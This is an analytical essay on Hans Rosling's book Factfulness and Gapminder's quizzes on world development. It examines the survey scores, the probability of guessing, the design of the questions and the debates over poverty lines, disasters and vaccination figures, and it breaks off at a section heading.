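# Why well-educated people get basic facts about the world wrong: Factfulness and the research on judgement errors

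## What does Factfulness claim?

Many people get basic facts about the world wrong, such as how many children get vaccines, whether extreme poverty is growing and how long a typical person lives. Psychologists, survey researchers and economists have studied these errors for decades, but much of the public learned about them from one book, *Factfulness: Ten Reasons We're Wrong About the World*, published in April 2018. Its British publisher, Hachette UK (2019), reported sales of more than a million copies.

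Hans Rosling (1948–2017), who narrates the book, was a Swedish physician and professor of international health at the Karolinska Institute. As a young doctor he ran a health district in northern Mozambique, where he began two decades of research on konzo, a paralytic disease. He later became famous for lectures with animated charts of countries growing richer and healthier. His son Ola Rosling, who built the software for the charts, and Ola's wife, Anna Rosling Rönnlund, co-wrote the book, which was published a year after Hans died of pancreatic cancer. The three had founded the Gapminder Foundation in Stockholm in 2005. In their online notes to the book, Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling (2018) describe Gapminder as an independent educational non-profit, "a fact tank, not a think tank". It gives away statistics and teaching material, and it writes the test questions that the book's argument is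 based on.

### The test

Rosling opens *Factfulness* with a quiz of 13 questions, each with three options. Three of them, slightly reworded:

1. Over the past 20 years, has the share of the world's people in extreme poverty (A) almost doubled, (B) stayed about the same or (C) almost halved?
2. What share of the world's one-year-olds have had a vaccine against at least one disease: (A) 20 per cent, (B) 50 per cent or (C) 80 per cent?
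3. The world has 2 billion children under 16. How many does the United Nations expect it to have in 2100: (A) 4 billion, (B) 3 billion or (C) 2 billion?

The answer is C each time. According to the notes by Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling, the World Bank estimated that 34 per cent of people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 1993 and 10.7 per cent in 2013. The vaccination figure was 88 per cent, which Gapminder rounded down to avoid overstating progress. In 2017, the UN's middle forecast was 1.96 billion children in 2100, slightly fewer than there were that year. Some critics object that the quiz, like the book, favours good news.

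Someone guessing at random would get about one question in three right, which is the chance level. Rosling illustrates this with imaginary chimpanzees that choose among bananas marked A, B and C and would average four correct answers out of 12. Gapminder leaves the 13th question, on whether climate experts expect warming, out of this count because it found little ignorance there. In 2017 Gapminder commissioned the polling firms Novus and Ipsos MORI to put the questions to about 12,000 members of the public in 14 countries. They averaged 2.2 correct answers out of 12.

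One person who scores two might just be an unlucky guesser, since about 18 per cent of pure guessers would score two or less. But the average score of 12,000 guessers would be within a few hundredths of four.

So something other than a lack of information must be leading people to wrong answers. Survey researchers usually use the term misperception for a false belief that a person actually holds, as distinct from not knowing. A customer who doesn't know when a shop closes will look it up or ask, but one who is sure that it closes at eight, when it closes at six, may arrive at seven and find it locked. Rosling thought that people did badly on his test because they held misperceptions. "Only actively wrong 'knowledge' can make us score so badly," he wrote, in a line that Fin24 quoted in *Why the world is a better place than you think* (2018). This doesn't quite follow, because someone who has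 never thought about vaccination, and who picks 50 per cent because it is the middle option, also gets the question wrong every time without any firm belief about vaccines.

### The ten instincts

Rosling begins his explanation with evolution. In the book's introduction, which Bookreporter reprints, he writes that human brains evolved in small bands of hunters and gatherers, where jumping to conclusions helped people escape danger and gossip was the only source of news. He compares the appetite for drama with the craving for sugar and fat, which was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now. Gapminder's *Factfulness* page adds that nobody can take in all the available information, so everyone has an "attention filter" that lets dramatic stories through more easily than dull ones. A person who builds a picture of the world from what gets through will end up with one that is too dramatic.

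Rosling divides the appetite for drama into ten "instincts" and gives each a chapter. The term is the book's own, and the list doesn't match any established list of instincts in psychology. The rules of thumb below follow Chuck Dziuban's (2019) chapter notes on *Factfulness*, except the one for generalization, which comes from *Around the World in Ten Dramatic Instincts* (2019), a review of the book.

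| Instinct | What people tend to do | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Divide the world into two groups, such as rich and poor, with nothing in between | Look for the majority |
| Negativity | Notice bad things more than good ones, and conclude that things are getting worse | Expect bad news |
| Straight line | Assume that a trend will simply carry on | Remember that curves come in different shapes |
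| Fear | Mistake what is frightening for what is dangerous | Calculate the risks |
| Size | Take a single number as impressive with nothing to compare it to | Get things in proportion |
| Generalization | Treat everyone in a category as alike | Question your categories |
| Destiny | Believe that countries, religions or cultures never change | Remember that slow change is still change |
| Single perspective | Reach for one favourite explanation or solution | Get a toolbox, not a hammer |
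| Blame | Look for a culprit when something goes wrong | Resist finding a scapegoat |
| Urgency | Feel that it is now or never | Take small steps |

Most of the rules come with more specific, practical checks. Gapminder warns in *The Gap Instinct* that two averages can differ while most of the people behind them overlap. Dziuban records the advice on negativity, which is to separate how bad something is from whether it is improving (child deaths can be far too many and still be falling) and to ask whether equally good news would have reached you. The check on fear is the formula risk = danger × exposure, so a shark poses no risk to someone who never enters the sea. The advice on big numbers is always to ask for a second number, ideally one to divide by, so that a total becomes a rate per person. The straight-line chapter gives the example of a baby, which no parent expects to keep growing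 as fast as it did in its first six months. The destiny chapter uses compound growth to show that slow change adds up, since growth of 1 per cent a year looks like standing still but doubles a quantity in 70 years.

*Factfulness* does not aim to get rid of the instincts. Rosling says that categories are indispensable and that a person who analysed every decision rationally could not get through the day. The ten instincts are also connected. He describes the destiny instinct as making false generalizations and imagined gaps look permanent, and he thinks a sense of urgency sets off the others. Some of the ten have little to do with the quiz. None of the 13 questions asks who is to blame for something or how fast to act, so a low score cannot be evidence for the blame instinct or the urgency instinct.

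### Where the research on biases comes from

*Factfulness* builds on much older research by the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *This Week's Citation Classic*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), dates the start of that research to 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak in a seminar and the two began talking about errors of judgement. Their central idea was that people often answer uncertain questions with a heuristic, a mental shortcut that is usually good enough. *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), starts with an everyday example: people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works because distant things look blurrier, but in poor visibility it makes everything seem farther away than it is.

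A cognitive bias is a tendency to make errors of judgement in the same direction. Someone who always allows 20 minutes for a 30-minute drive has a bias. If they allowed ten minutes too many as often as ten too few, their estimates would be inaccurate but not biased, because the errors would cancel out over many trips.

The 1974 paper described three heuristics. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how well it resembles a typical member (representativeness), judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimate a number by adjusting from whatever figure they start with (anchoring). In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group had heard that the pool contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other had heard the reverse. The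 first group's odds should have been 5.44 times the second's under the rules of probability, but both groups gave essentially the same answers because they judged by resemblance and ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

This method compares intuition with the laws of probability, while Gapminder compares beliefs with published statistics. A person can do badly on either test without doing badly on the other. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling name Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) among the books that changed their thinking. But they acknowledge that psychologists try to capture biases in experiments that others can replicate or refute, and that their own list of instincts was not produced that way. They call the instincts "our hypothesis".

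### Five claims that can be tested

Rosling tells all this as one story. It contains at least five separate claims, and evidence for one may say little about the next.

1. *People score below the chance level on basic questions about the world.* This is the easiest to check, since it takes only the questions, the correct answers and a representative sample. The catch is in the options. Gapminder's question on world life expectancy offers 50, 60 and 70 years, with 70 correct. Had it offered 70, 80 and 90, the same people with the same beliefs would surely have scored far better. Gapminder settled on its three figures after trying the question with an open answer field, so it already knew roughly where the public's guesses fell.

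2. *The errors lean towards a world more dramatic than the real one.* If people were guessing, Rosling argues, their mistakes would fall evenly on the two wrong options, and instead they bunch on one side. Here too the design matters. In most of the 12 scored questions the options form a scale and the correct answer stands at the more hopeful end, so that every available mistake is a gloomy one. Two findings would be more telling: that people prefer the worst option to the merely bad one, or that they also err on the gloomy side when the truth lies in the middle.

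3. *Educated people do no better.* Rosling had tested medical students, university lecturers, eminent scientists, investment bankers, journalists and senior politicians, and he reports that most of them got most answers wrong, some groups doing worse than the general public. He concluded that intelligence was not the issue. Lecture audiences are not random samples, however, and the conditions in a hall differ from those of an online poll. A proper test would compare people with more and less schooling who answer the same questions in the same survey. It would also separate schooling from reasoning ability and from expertise in the subject.

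4. *Inborn instincts are the cause.* The book's introduction states this flatly: humans are "hard-wired". Elsewhere Gapminder writes that the instincts "seem to be" so, and the authors' notes, with their talk of a hypothesis, are more cautious still. There are rival explanations, and some of them are Rosling's own. He complains that people go on believing what they learned at school long after it has gone out of date, and Gapminder now describes common misconceptions as views that may have been accurate 70 years ago. It also points to relentless negativity in the news. Rosling would reply that journalists serve an audience whose attention the instincts already govern, but a test score cannot settle that. An old textbook and a fearful brain can produce the same wrong answer about child vaccination. To tell them apart one needs questions on which they would lead to different mistakes, or experiments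 that change one and leave the other alone.

5. *Habits of thought can correct the errors.* "Factfulness" is Gapminder's name for the habit of holding only opinions that strong facts support. Rosling compares it with a healthy diet and regular exercise, and he promises readers that they will do much better by the end of the book because they will have acquired thinking tools, without having to memorise statistics. That is a strong promise, and it is easy to test badly. A reader who finishes the book and then answers the same 13 questions has seen the answers. The fair trial would use questions on matters that the book never mentions, put some months later to people who had read it and to similar people who had not. Gapminder has since put much of its effort into another remedy, a free online service called the Worldview Upgrader, on which users find out which particular facts they have wrong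 and learn the right ones. That could work even if the ten rules of thumb do not, because it asks people to do the very thing that Rosling had told his readers they could skip.

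## What do the Gapminder test scores show?

The main evidence that people score worse than chance is Gapminder's 2017 survey. It covered 14 countries, all rich by world standards: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United States. According to Gapminder, Ipsos MORI interviewed 10,024 people aged up to 64 in 12 of these countries, about 500 each in Belgium, Hungary, South Korea and Sweden and about 1,000 in each of the others. Novus interviewed 1,221 people in Norway and 1,000 in Finland, aged 18 to 79.

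Both firms used online panels (pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys) and weighted the results to match each country's population. The response rate was 43 per cent in Norway and 36 per cent in Finland. People who ignore a survey may know more or less than those who answer it, and the survey results don't show which. Some respondents look up the answers, which would raise the average score. Others click at random to finish quickly, which would pull the average towards four out of 12. The actual average was 2.2, so neither habit can explain the low score.

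Only 10 per cent of respondents beat chance by getting five or more answers right, and 15 per cent got all 12 wrong. One person out of about 12,000 got 11 right, according to a Gapminder guide for teachers, and nobody got all 12.

Scores differ a lot between questions and were lowest on girls' schooling. Only 7 per cent of respondents knew that about 60 per cent of girls in low-income countries finish primary school, according to Gapminder's *Fact Question 1*. On extreme poverty, 9 per cent knew that the share of people living in it had almost halved. Another 60 per cent thought it had almost doubled and nearly a third thought it had stayed the same, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living*. Sweden and Norway did best, with 25 per cent right, and Hungary did worst, with 2 per cent. In the United States, 5 per cent were right and 66 per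 cent chose "almost doubled", according to Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter.

In Gapminder's *How many of the world's 1-year-old children today have been vaccinated*, 13 per cent of respondents answered correctly, 45 per cent chose the middle option of 50 per cent, and 43 per cent chose the lowest, 20 per cent. Wrong answers were less evenly split in Gapminder's *How many people in the world have some access to electricity?*, where 22 per cent knew that about 80 per cent of people have some access, about six in ten chose the middle option of 50 per cent, and the most pessimistic option was the least popular.

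People narrowly beat chance on one of the 12 scored questions. In Gapminder's *What is the life expectancy of the world today?*, 37 per cent chose the correct answer of 70 years. South Koreans did best, with 49 per cent. Norwegians did worst, with 25 per cent, although they had tied for first on poverty and come top on electricity. Countries that do well on one of these subjects don't seem much more likely to do well on the others.

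### What would guessers score?

Someone who guesses has a two-thirds chance of getting any one question wrong. The chance of getting all 12 wrong is two-thirds multiplied by itself 12 times, which is about 0.8 per cent. More generally, the chance of getting exactly *k* answers right is

P(*k*) = C(12, *k*) × (1/3)^*k* × (2/3)^(12−*k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 12. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four correct answers come to about 0.8, 4.6, 12.7, 21.2 and 23.8 per cent. They add up to about 63 per cent, so a guesser gets five or more right about 37 per cent of the time.

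If 12,000 people guessed at random, fewer than 100 would get every question wrong and about 4,400 would get five or more right. In Gapminder's survey, about 1,800 people got every question wrong and about 1,200 got five or more right. Sampling error could not plausibly produce gaps that large.

The spread of scores also suggests that some people know more than others. On average, respondents got 2.2 questions right, or 18 per cent. If everyone had had an 18 per cent chance on every question, about 9 per cent of people would have got none right and about 5 per cent would have got five or more. The real figures were 15 and 10 per cent. Differences in difficulty between the questions don't explain this, because on their own they would have made both groups smaller.

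The scores also put a limit on how many people could have been guessing. Suppose that some people know the answer to a question, some guess at random, and something draws the rest to a wrong answer. A third of the guessers will be right by luck. Only 9 per cent of respondents got the poverty question right, so even if nobody knew the answer, at most 27 per cent could have been guessing. Something must have drawn at least 73 per cent to a wrong answer, and more if a few people did know the right one. The table applies the same calculation to the other questions.

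| Question | Correct answers | Smallest possible share drawn to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Girls finishing primary school | 7% | 79% |
| Extreme poverty | 9% | 73% |
| Vaccination | 13% | 61% |
| Electricity | 22% | 34% |
| Life expectancy | 37% | 0% |

So random guessing can't explain the first three results and can explain only part of the fourth. The life expectancy score is consistent with most people guessing and a few knowing the answer.

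### Does a score below chance show bias?

Like Rosling, Gapminder attributes the low scores to "wrong 'knowledge'". But people can give a wrong answer without holding a false belief. For example, someone might pick 50 per cent on the vaccination question only because it is the middle option.

In the quiz as printed in *Factfulness*, a person who ticked B, the middle option, every time would score two out of 12, almost exactly the human average. That is because nine of the questions offer an ordered scale of numbers or trends with the right answer at one end, so choosing the middle on those nine is always a mistake, whatever the reason for it.

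This may explain much of the electricity result. It can't explain the poverty result, where the middle option was "remained roughly the same" and twice as many people chose the worst option as chose that one. Nor can it explain why 43 per cent thought that only a fifth of the world's children had had a vaccine. If those people chose the option closest to their estimate, they thought that the figure was under 35 per cent. It was 88, so they were too pessimistic by more than 50 percentage points.

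The three options also make the test coarse, so people with nearly the same belief can get different marks. Gapminder's figure for access to electricity was 85 per cent. A person who believed it was 64 per cent would pick 50 and get no mark, while a person who believed it was 66 per cent would pick 80 and get one.

The wording of the questions also causes problems. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling explain that they deliberately left "low-income countries" undefined, partly to find out how people interpret the term. The World Bank applied it to 31 countries with 9 per cent of the world's population. Someone who pictures only the most war-torn of them, and answers that 40 per cent of girls there finish primary school, may have misunderstood the term but be roughly right about the girls they have in mind. The score doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from misunderstanding the term or from misjudging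 how many girls finish school.

Perhaps the most serious gap is that every question had only three answers, with no "don't know" option and no way for people to show how sure they were. Someone who firmly believes that poverty has doubled ticks the same box as someone with a faint hunch that things are bad. The hunch would still count as a bias, because it is an error in one direction, but it is not a misperception in the strict sense. Gapminder would need evidence about confidence to support its claim about wrong "knowledge", and the test doesn't collect any.

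Gapminder has some better evidence that people tend to be too pessimistic about the world. Most people who answered the open version of the life expectancy question, which had no answer options to mislead them, wrote 50 or 60 years, according to Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling. The true figure was about 72.

In 2021 Gapminder also asked people in Britain, Japan and Brazil about vaccination, primary schooling and electricity in each of 197 countries, giving them seven options instead of three. As Gapminder describes the results, people were roughly right about Western countries and guessed far too low for almost all others. For Senegal, the average estimates were that 10 per cent of babies had received a vaccine (the official figure was 96), 20 per cent of children were in primary school (76) and 26 per cent of people had electricity (67). The schooling and electricity errors matter most here,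 because the official figures left respondents room to guess too high as well as too low.

This pilot was small, with roughly 35 usable answers per country for each question. Gapminder used Google Surveys because it was cheap, and estimated that about 70 per cent of the answers to its seven-option questions were noise from people clicking through. It used control questions to find these people and removed their answers. This made the measured error a good deal larger, because random clicks would have pulled the average estimate for Senegal up towards 50 per cent. In the remaining answers, nobody chose any of the four highest options for vaccination in Senegal, which is tidier than survey data usually are. The direction of the error is probably right, since random clicking would tend to hide it, but I would not rely on the exact figures.

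### How did Gapminder choose the questions?

Gapminder left the climate question out of the score because 87 per cent of respondents got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from guessing. But leaving it out makes the results look more striking. Only 13 per cent got the climate question wrong, so if it had counted, no more than 13 per cent could have scored zero.

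Gapminder left a question out of the score because people did well on it, and that reason matters more than the effect on the score. Gapminder seems to choose its questions in much the same way. It says it asks the public thousands of questions, compares the answers with reliable data and picks out "the worst global misconceptions". Its guide for teachers describes the 2017 quiz as 12 difficult questions and a simple one.

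This is a sensible way to find errors worth correcting, but it makes the average score hard to interpret. Suppose the public averaged 45 per cent on 1,000 three-option questions, which is better than guessing, and scored between 33 and 57 per cent on about two-thirds of them. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the 12 worst questions would average about 14 per cent, which is lower than the 18 per cent in Gapminder's survey. So we can't infer from the 2017 score how much people know about the world in general, only that they are wrong about these particular things, which include important subjects such as poverty, vaccination and schooling.

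The choice of questions also affects whether people seem too pessimistic or too optimistic. On all nine questions with an ordered scale, the most hopeful option is correct, so every wrong answer is too pessimistic. *Can the book “Factfulness” be improved?*, a critique by the Overpopulation Project, a group concerned about population growth and the environment, proposes questions about shrinking wildlife populations, coral bleaching, deforestation, overfishing and wealth inequality. The bleakest option is correct on each of these, and a public that did badly on them would seem too optimistic.

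A comment posted under Ola Rosling's name below that article welcomed the questions and promised to test them, along with other wordings and open answers. It also pointed out a flaw in the question on fish stocks, where the correct answer, 34 per cent, is the highest option. People might believe the true figure is higher, and their answers would not show it. This criticism is fair and applies equally to Gapminder's own questions. Someone who thinks that 99 per cent of the world's children have had a vaccine gets the same mark as someone who thinks that 70 per cent have.

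### Did later Gapminder surveys find the same thing?

Gapminder has repeated the exercise with new questions and, in some cases, in poorer countries. The scores are strikingly similar.

| Gapminder survey | Who answered | Average score | Guessers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World facts, 2017 | About 12,000 people in 14 countries | 2.2 of 12 (18%) | 4 |
| Health in Europe, 2019 | The public in Britain, France and Germany | 1.9 of 9 (21%) | 3 |
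| Sustainable Development Goals, 2020 | 1,036 people in four Nordic countries | 3.2 of 18 (18%) | 6 |
| Refugees, 2023 | The public in seven countries | 2.1 of 9 (23%) | 3 |

In its largest survey, Gapminder asked 15,500 people in 31 countries 18 questions. According to Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019*, people wrongly believed that the population in low-income countries was growing, that very few girls there finished primary school and that the number of young children kept rising.

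The 2020 survey tested knowledge related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health, the environment and other matters. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020) reports that 5 per cent of respondents got all 18 questions wrong. Fewer than one person in 1,000 would do so by guessing at random. Only 7 per cent of respondents got seven or more right, compared with 39 per cent of people guessing at random. Average scores were similar in the four countries, ranging from 3.1 in Finland to 3.4 in Sweden, according to Gapminder's *People are systematically wrong about the world!* (2020).

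These questions have the same weakness as the 2017 ones, and it is clearer here. Sixteen of the 18 have ordered options, and the right answer is always at one end. Fifteen ask for a percentage at one point in time. In nine of these, the true share is under a third and the right answer is the lowest option. In five, the true share is 60 per cent or more and the right answer is the highest. Anyone who guesses towards the middle, as people often do with shares of any kind, will get all 14 wrong. The fifteenth asks for the share of companies with a woman as top manager, and the right answer, 18 per cent, is the highest option, above 10 and 2 per cent.

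The later surveys are more useful for judging whether people are too gloomy, because some of the errors in them are too optimistic. Fossil fuels supply about 81 per cent of the world's energy, but a majority in all five countries, including a smaller British sample, thought the figure was much lower. Gapminder's explanation is that people hear a lot about clean technology and assume it has already replaced much of the old kind. In Gapminder's *European Health Misconception Study 2019*, people wrongly thought HIV cases were falling and overestimated how long Eastern Europeans live, but they also thought childhood obesity and depression were more common than they are. In Gapminder's *Refugee Misconception Study 2023*, many people greatly overestimated the number of refugees, putting it in the hundreds of millions, but they were too optimistic in believing that exile is usually short and that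 refugees' basic needs are met.

An appetite for bad news doesn't explain that mixture very well. How much people have heard about each subject may explain it better, since a subject can be prominent in the news for hopeful or frightening reasons.

The seven countries in the refugee survey host very different numbers of refugees, but their average scores were close, from 1.9 out of nine in Germany to 2.5 in Kenya. Respondents who wanted their country to take in more refugees scored almost the same as those who wanted fewer. That counts against the idea that people get these facts wrong mainly because the wrong answers suit their politics. It doesn't rule that idea out, because the two groups might make different mistakes and still get the same total.

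Gapminder is more careful in some places than in others about what causes the errors. In the 2020 report, it writes that people "must" suffer from systematic misconceptions, "probably" because they see similar images in the media. Later in the report, it calls the work "not an academic study" and hopes that others will investigate where the errors come from. In its *Studies*, Gapminder says it doesn't know exactly where they come from.

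### What have other surveys found?

No one seems to have published an independent assessment of the Gapminder test. Such a study might give the same people the questions with three options, with open answers and with a question about how sure they are, then compare the results. Without one, the best check is whether surveys with different wording find the same errors.

People also did worse than guessing on a simpler question about poverty. Ipsos MORI asked 26,489 people in 28 countries whether the share of people in extreme poverty had increased, decreased or stayed the same over 20 years. *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (Our World in Data, 2018) reports that 52 per cent thought it had increased and 20 per cent knew it had decreased. That 20 per cent is better than the 9 per cent in Gapminder's survey, partly because nobody had to know how far poverty had fallen and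 partly because the 28 countries included poorer ones, where people did better. It is still well below the third who would be right by guessing. On child mortality in developing regions, 39 per cent were right, slightly more than by guessing.

The Dutch research firm Motivaction had found much the same a little earlier. Its Glocalities survey questioned 26,000 people in 24 countries online between December 2015 and February 2016. According to Oxfam's *Global survey suggests new efforts to reframe communications for continued success*, 87 per cent thought that global poverty had stayed the same or got worse over 20 years, and only 1 per cent knew that it had halved. In China 50 per cent knew that it had decreased, compared with 8 per cent in Germany and the United States. (A news report by VOA has half of the Chinese respondents knowing that poverty had halved. That can't be right if the samples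 were of similar size, because the Chinese alone would then have made up about 2 per cent of all respondents.)

Martijn Lampert, Motivaction's research director, attributed the difference to experience, because Chinese people had seen poverty fall around them. If he is right, that is a problem for any explanation that relies only on instincts all humans share, since those should work the same way in China and Germany. But the Chinese respondents may not have known more about the world. People in both countries could be using the same shortcut, assuming that the rest of the world is like home, which gives the right answer to this question in China and the wrong one in Germany.

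Scores on the Gapminder questions are also not always as low as 2.2. Firstlinks, then called Cuffelinks, put all 13 to its readers, and almost 5,000 answered. Firstlinks' *Gapminder Test 2018 on Global Development* reports an average of 4.8 out of 13, and its *Results* shows that readers beat chance on six questions and the Australian public on ten. The readers were volunteers with an interest in finance, and some may have looked up the answers. But 95 per cent got the climate question right, and without it they averaged just under four out of 12, about the same as Rosling's chimpanzees. Only 16 per cent knew how many girls finish primary school.

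The most puzzling results come from the country of Georgia. *The dichotomy of progress* (Alkhanishvili, 2026) reports a face-to-face survey of 1,876 adults there between May and July 2023. Respondents answered questions about how three things had changed worldwide over the past 100 years. While 98 per cent knew that fewer children die before the age of five, only 36 per cent knew that the world's population had grown, and only 18 per cent knew that life expectancy had risen.

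The first and last of these figures are hard to reconcile. Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone born, so deaths of small children pull it down sharply, and the fall in those deaths was one of the main reasons it rose. Yet at least 80 per cent of respondents must have known that child deaths had fallen without also saying that people live longer. They may have taken "life expectancy" to mean the age that healthy adults reach, or never have connected the two facts. The sample was two-thirds women and mostly rural, but weighting it to match the population changed the results by less than one percentage point.

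Respondents could answer "don't know", which Gapminder's could not, but Alkhanishvili combined those answers, and refusals, with the wrong ones. If half of the respondents said they didn't know how life expectancy had changed, then 18 per cent right would mean that 36 per cent of those who gave an answer were correct, about the score expected from guessing. If nobody said so, about four in five chose a wrong answer. The published figures fit either case. They do make general pessimism an unlikely explanation, because people who assumed that everything was getting worse would also have got child mortality wrong.

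## Are the test's correct answers correct and balanced?

Low scores are evidence of error only if Gapminder's answers are right. Most of the answers come from UN agencies or the World Bank, and the figures behind them are mostly from 2017 or earlier. Four answers depend heavily on the definitions of poverty, natural disaster, vaccinated child and endangered species.

### Has extreme poverty almost halved?

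When *Factfulness* came out, the World Bank counted people as extremely poor if they lived on less than $1.90 a day in 2011 prices. The Bank adjusts for the cost of living, so $1.90 means what that sum would have bought in the United States, not the larger amount it would buy in Malawi. Gapminder reports that, by this measure, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell by more than two-thirds, from 29.5 per cent in 1997 to 9.1 per cent in 2017. The "correct" option, "almost halved", therefore understated the fall.

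The estimates are rough because the poorest people are mostly subsistence farmers and slum dwellers whose earnings leave few records. World Bank staff told Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling that the totals could be wrong by about half a billion people, which is a lot compared with the 2013 total of roughly 770 million. But even if the 2013 figure was half a billion too low and the 1993 figure was exact, the share would still have fallen from 34 per cent to about 18 per cent.

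In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) changed its extreme poverty line, which it bases on how the poorest countries define poverty, from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. Our World in Data points out that the revision changed both the line and the estimates of how much people live on. According to the UN Statistics Division's *End poverty in all its forms everywhere*, the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2025 rose from 677 million to 808 million, though nobody had become poorer. The number who had escaped extreme poverty since 1990 also rose, from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

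On the new line, 43 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1990 and about 13 per cent in 2015. The World Bank (2026) estimates 10.1 per cent for 2024 and projects 9.8 per cent for 2026. A steady fall between 1990 and 2015 is a reasonable assumption and would put the 2006 share at about 24 per cent. So the share has more than halved in the past 20 years on this definition too.

Almost all of that fall happened before 2019, and the rate hasn't changed since then, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a summary of the World Bank's latest poverty report. If the pace of 2000–2013 had continued, another 243 million people would have left extreme poverty. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* explains why the decline stopped. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, and India followed about a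 decade later. Most people who are still extremely poor live where the rate is stagnant or rising. If that continues, the World Bank's staff expect little progress by 2030 and probably an increase by 2050. The question always asks about "the last 20 years", so by the late 2030s its correct answer could well be "remained roughly the same".

### Is the poverty line too low?

In 2019 the anthropologist Jason Hickel argued, in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker and elsewhere, that the World Bank's poverty line was far too low. He preferred $7.40 a day, which he considered the minimum for basic nutrition and a normal lifespan. By that standard the share of people in poverty fell only from 71 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in 2013, and the number of poor people rose. The Current Affairs essay *Why ‘Factfulness’ Cannot Save Us* also calls the World Bank's line "pitifully low". It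 objects to Rosling's claim that billions of people have "escaped misery", since someone on $4 a day can fall back after one serious illness. According to the notes in *Factfulness*, perhaps half of those who leave extreme poverty return to it within a year or two.

Pinker and the economist Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, replied that the share of people in poverty has fallen whichever poverty line is used. Hickel's figures support them on the direction of the trend but not its size.

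| Poverty line | Share of the world's people below it | Has it almost halved? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 (2011 prices), used in the book | 29.5% in 1997, 9.1% in 2017 | Yes, and more |
| $3.00 (2021 prices), used since 2025 | About 24% in 2006, 9.8% in 2026 | Yes, and more |
| $3.00, but only since 2019 | About 10% throughout | No |
| $7.40 (2011 prices), Hickel's choice | 71% in 1981, 58% in 2013 | No |
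| $30, roughly the poverty line in rich countries | About 80% now | No, since twice 80% is more than everyone |

Sixty per cent of Gapminder's respondents chose "almost doubled", which is wrong under all of these poverty lines. The dispute might excuse those who answered "remained roughly the same" with a higher standard of poverty in mind, but they were a minority.

*Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, by three World Bank economists, defends the low line. They calculate that it amounts to $675 a month for a family of six in 2026 prices, and they argue that its purpose is to direct attention to the people in greatest need. A line of $30 would draw attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below it. They also mention two recent proposals to add a much higher line to the existing one. One of these, from Roser's organisation,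 is for a line 15 times as high. So both sides now accept that one low line is not enough.

Since 2019, the low poverty line has made progress look worse than higher lines do, whereas Hickel thought it made progress look better than it was. According to Crónica Viva, poverty has kept falling at its earlier pace on the lines of $4.20 and $8.30 a day, while the rate on the $3.00 line has stayed flat.

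Hickel also objected that the poverty data start in 1981, so figures going back to 1800 are very uncertain. The Swedish sociologist Roland Paulsen repeats the same point in *Why You Shouldn’t Listen to Self-Serving Optimists Like Hans Rosling*. The objection affects the book's statement that 85 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1800, but not the test question, which covers only the last 20 years.

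### Disasters, vaccines and three species

The correct answer on natural disasters is that yearly deaths have fallen to less than half over the past hundred years. According to Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling, disasters killed an average of 325,742 people a year in 1907–1916 and 80,386 a year in 2007–2016, a fall of 75 per cent. Deaths per million people fell by 94 per cent, from 181 to 11. Earlier records probably missed many disasters, so the true fall was probably larger.

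The weak point of this answer is the definition of a disaster. The notes list epidemics among the events in the database but don't make clear whether the averages include them. If they do, the answer is now wrong. Covid-19 has caused about 7 million reported deaths, which alone would put the average for 2017–2026 at around 700,000 a year, more than double the figure for 1907–1916. But few people would call a pandemic a natural disaster, and the Swedish economist Andreas Bergh (2024), in *Blir världen fortfarande bättre?* ("Is the world still getting better?"), reports that yearly deaths from natural disasters are still falling. Current Affairs adds that climate change is causing more floods, storms and heatwaves. Deaths can fall even as the weather gets worse, because warnings and sturdier buildings can save lives.

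The vaccination answer depends on the words "against some disease". It is based on the 88 per cent coverage of the tuberculosis vaccine, which reached more children than any other. Coverage was 85 per cent for a first measles dose, 42 per cent for the pneumococcal vaccine and 15 per cent for rotavirus. If Gapminder had asked about pneumococcal disease, the closest option would have been the middle one, 50 per cent, and for rotavirus the lowest, 20 per cent. But the question as worded has a clear answer, and it hasn't changed. For 2024, the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 89 per cent of infants had received at least one dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Coverage has stopped improving, however, with the polio figure at 85 per cent in 2016 and 86 per cent in 2019.

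The species question is the weakest of the four. It asks how many of three animals, the tiger, the giant panda and the black rhino, are more critically endangered today than in 1996, and the answer is none. Gapminder relies on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which grades species by extinction risk. The tiger was "endangered" in 1996 and still is, and the panda has moved to the milder grade of "vulnerable". The black rhino was already "critically endangered" in 1996, the last grade before extinction in the wild, so its grade could have got worse only if it had died out in the wild. Its numbers have grown slowly, from about 5,000 in 2016 to more than 6,000. But the question is a poor guide to wildlife in general, because these are three famous species that conservationists have spent a lot of money protecting.

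Definitions matter less for the other answers, because most have a wide margin. Gapminder counts a household as having some access to electricity even if it has 60 power cuts a week, but the figure would have to drop from 85 to below 65 per cent before the middle option became the closest. The figure for girls finishing primary school, 63 per cent, is probably too high because it measures how many start the final year, at any age, but anything above 50 per cent leaves the answer unchanged. World life expectancy dipped during the pandemic and then recovered to 73 years in 2023.

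### Which trends have turned since the book?

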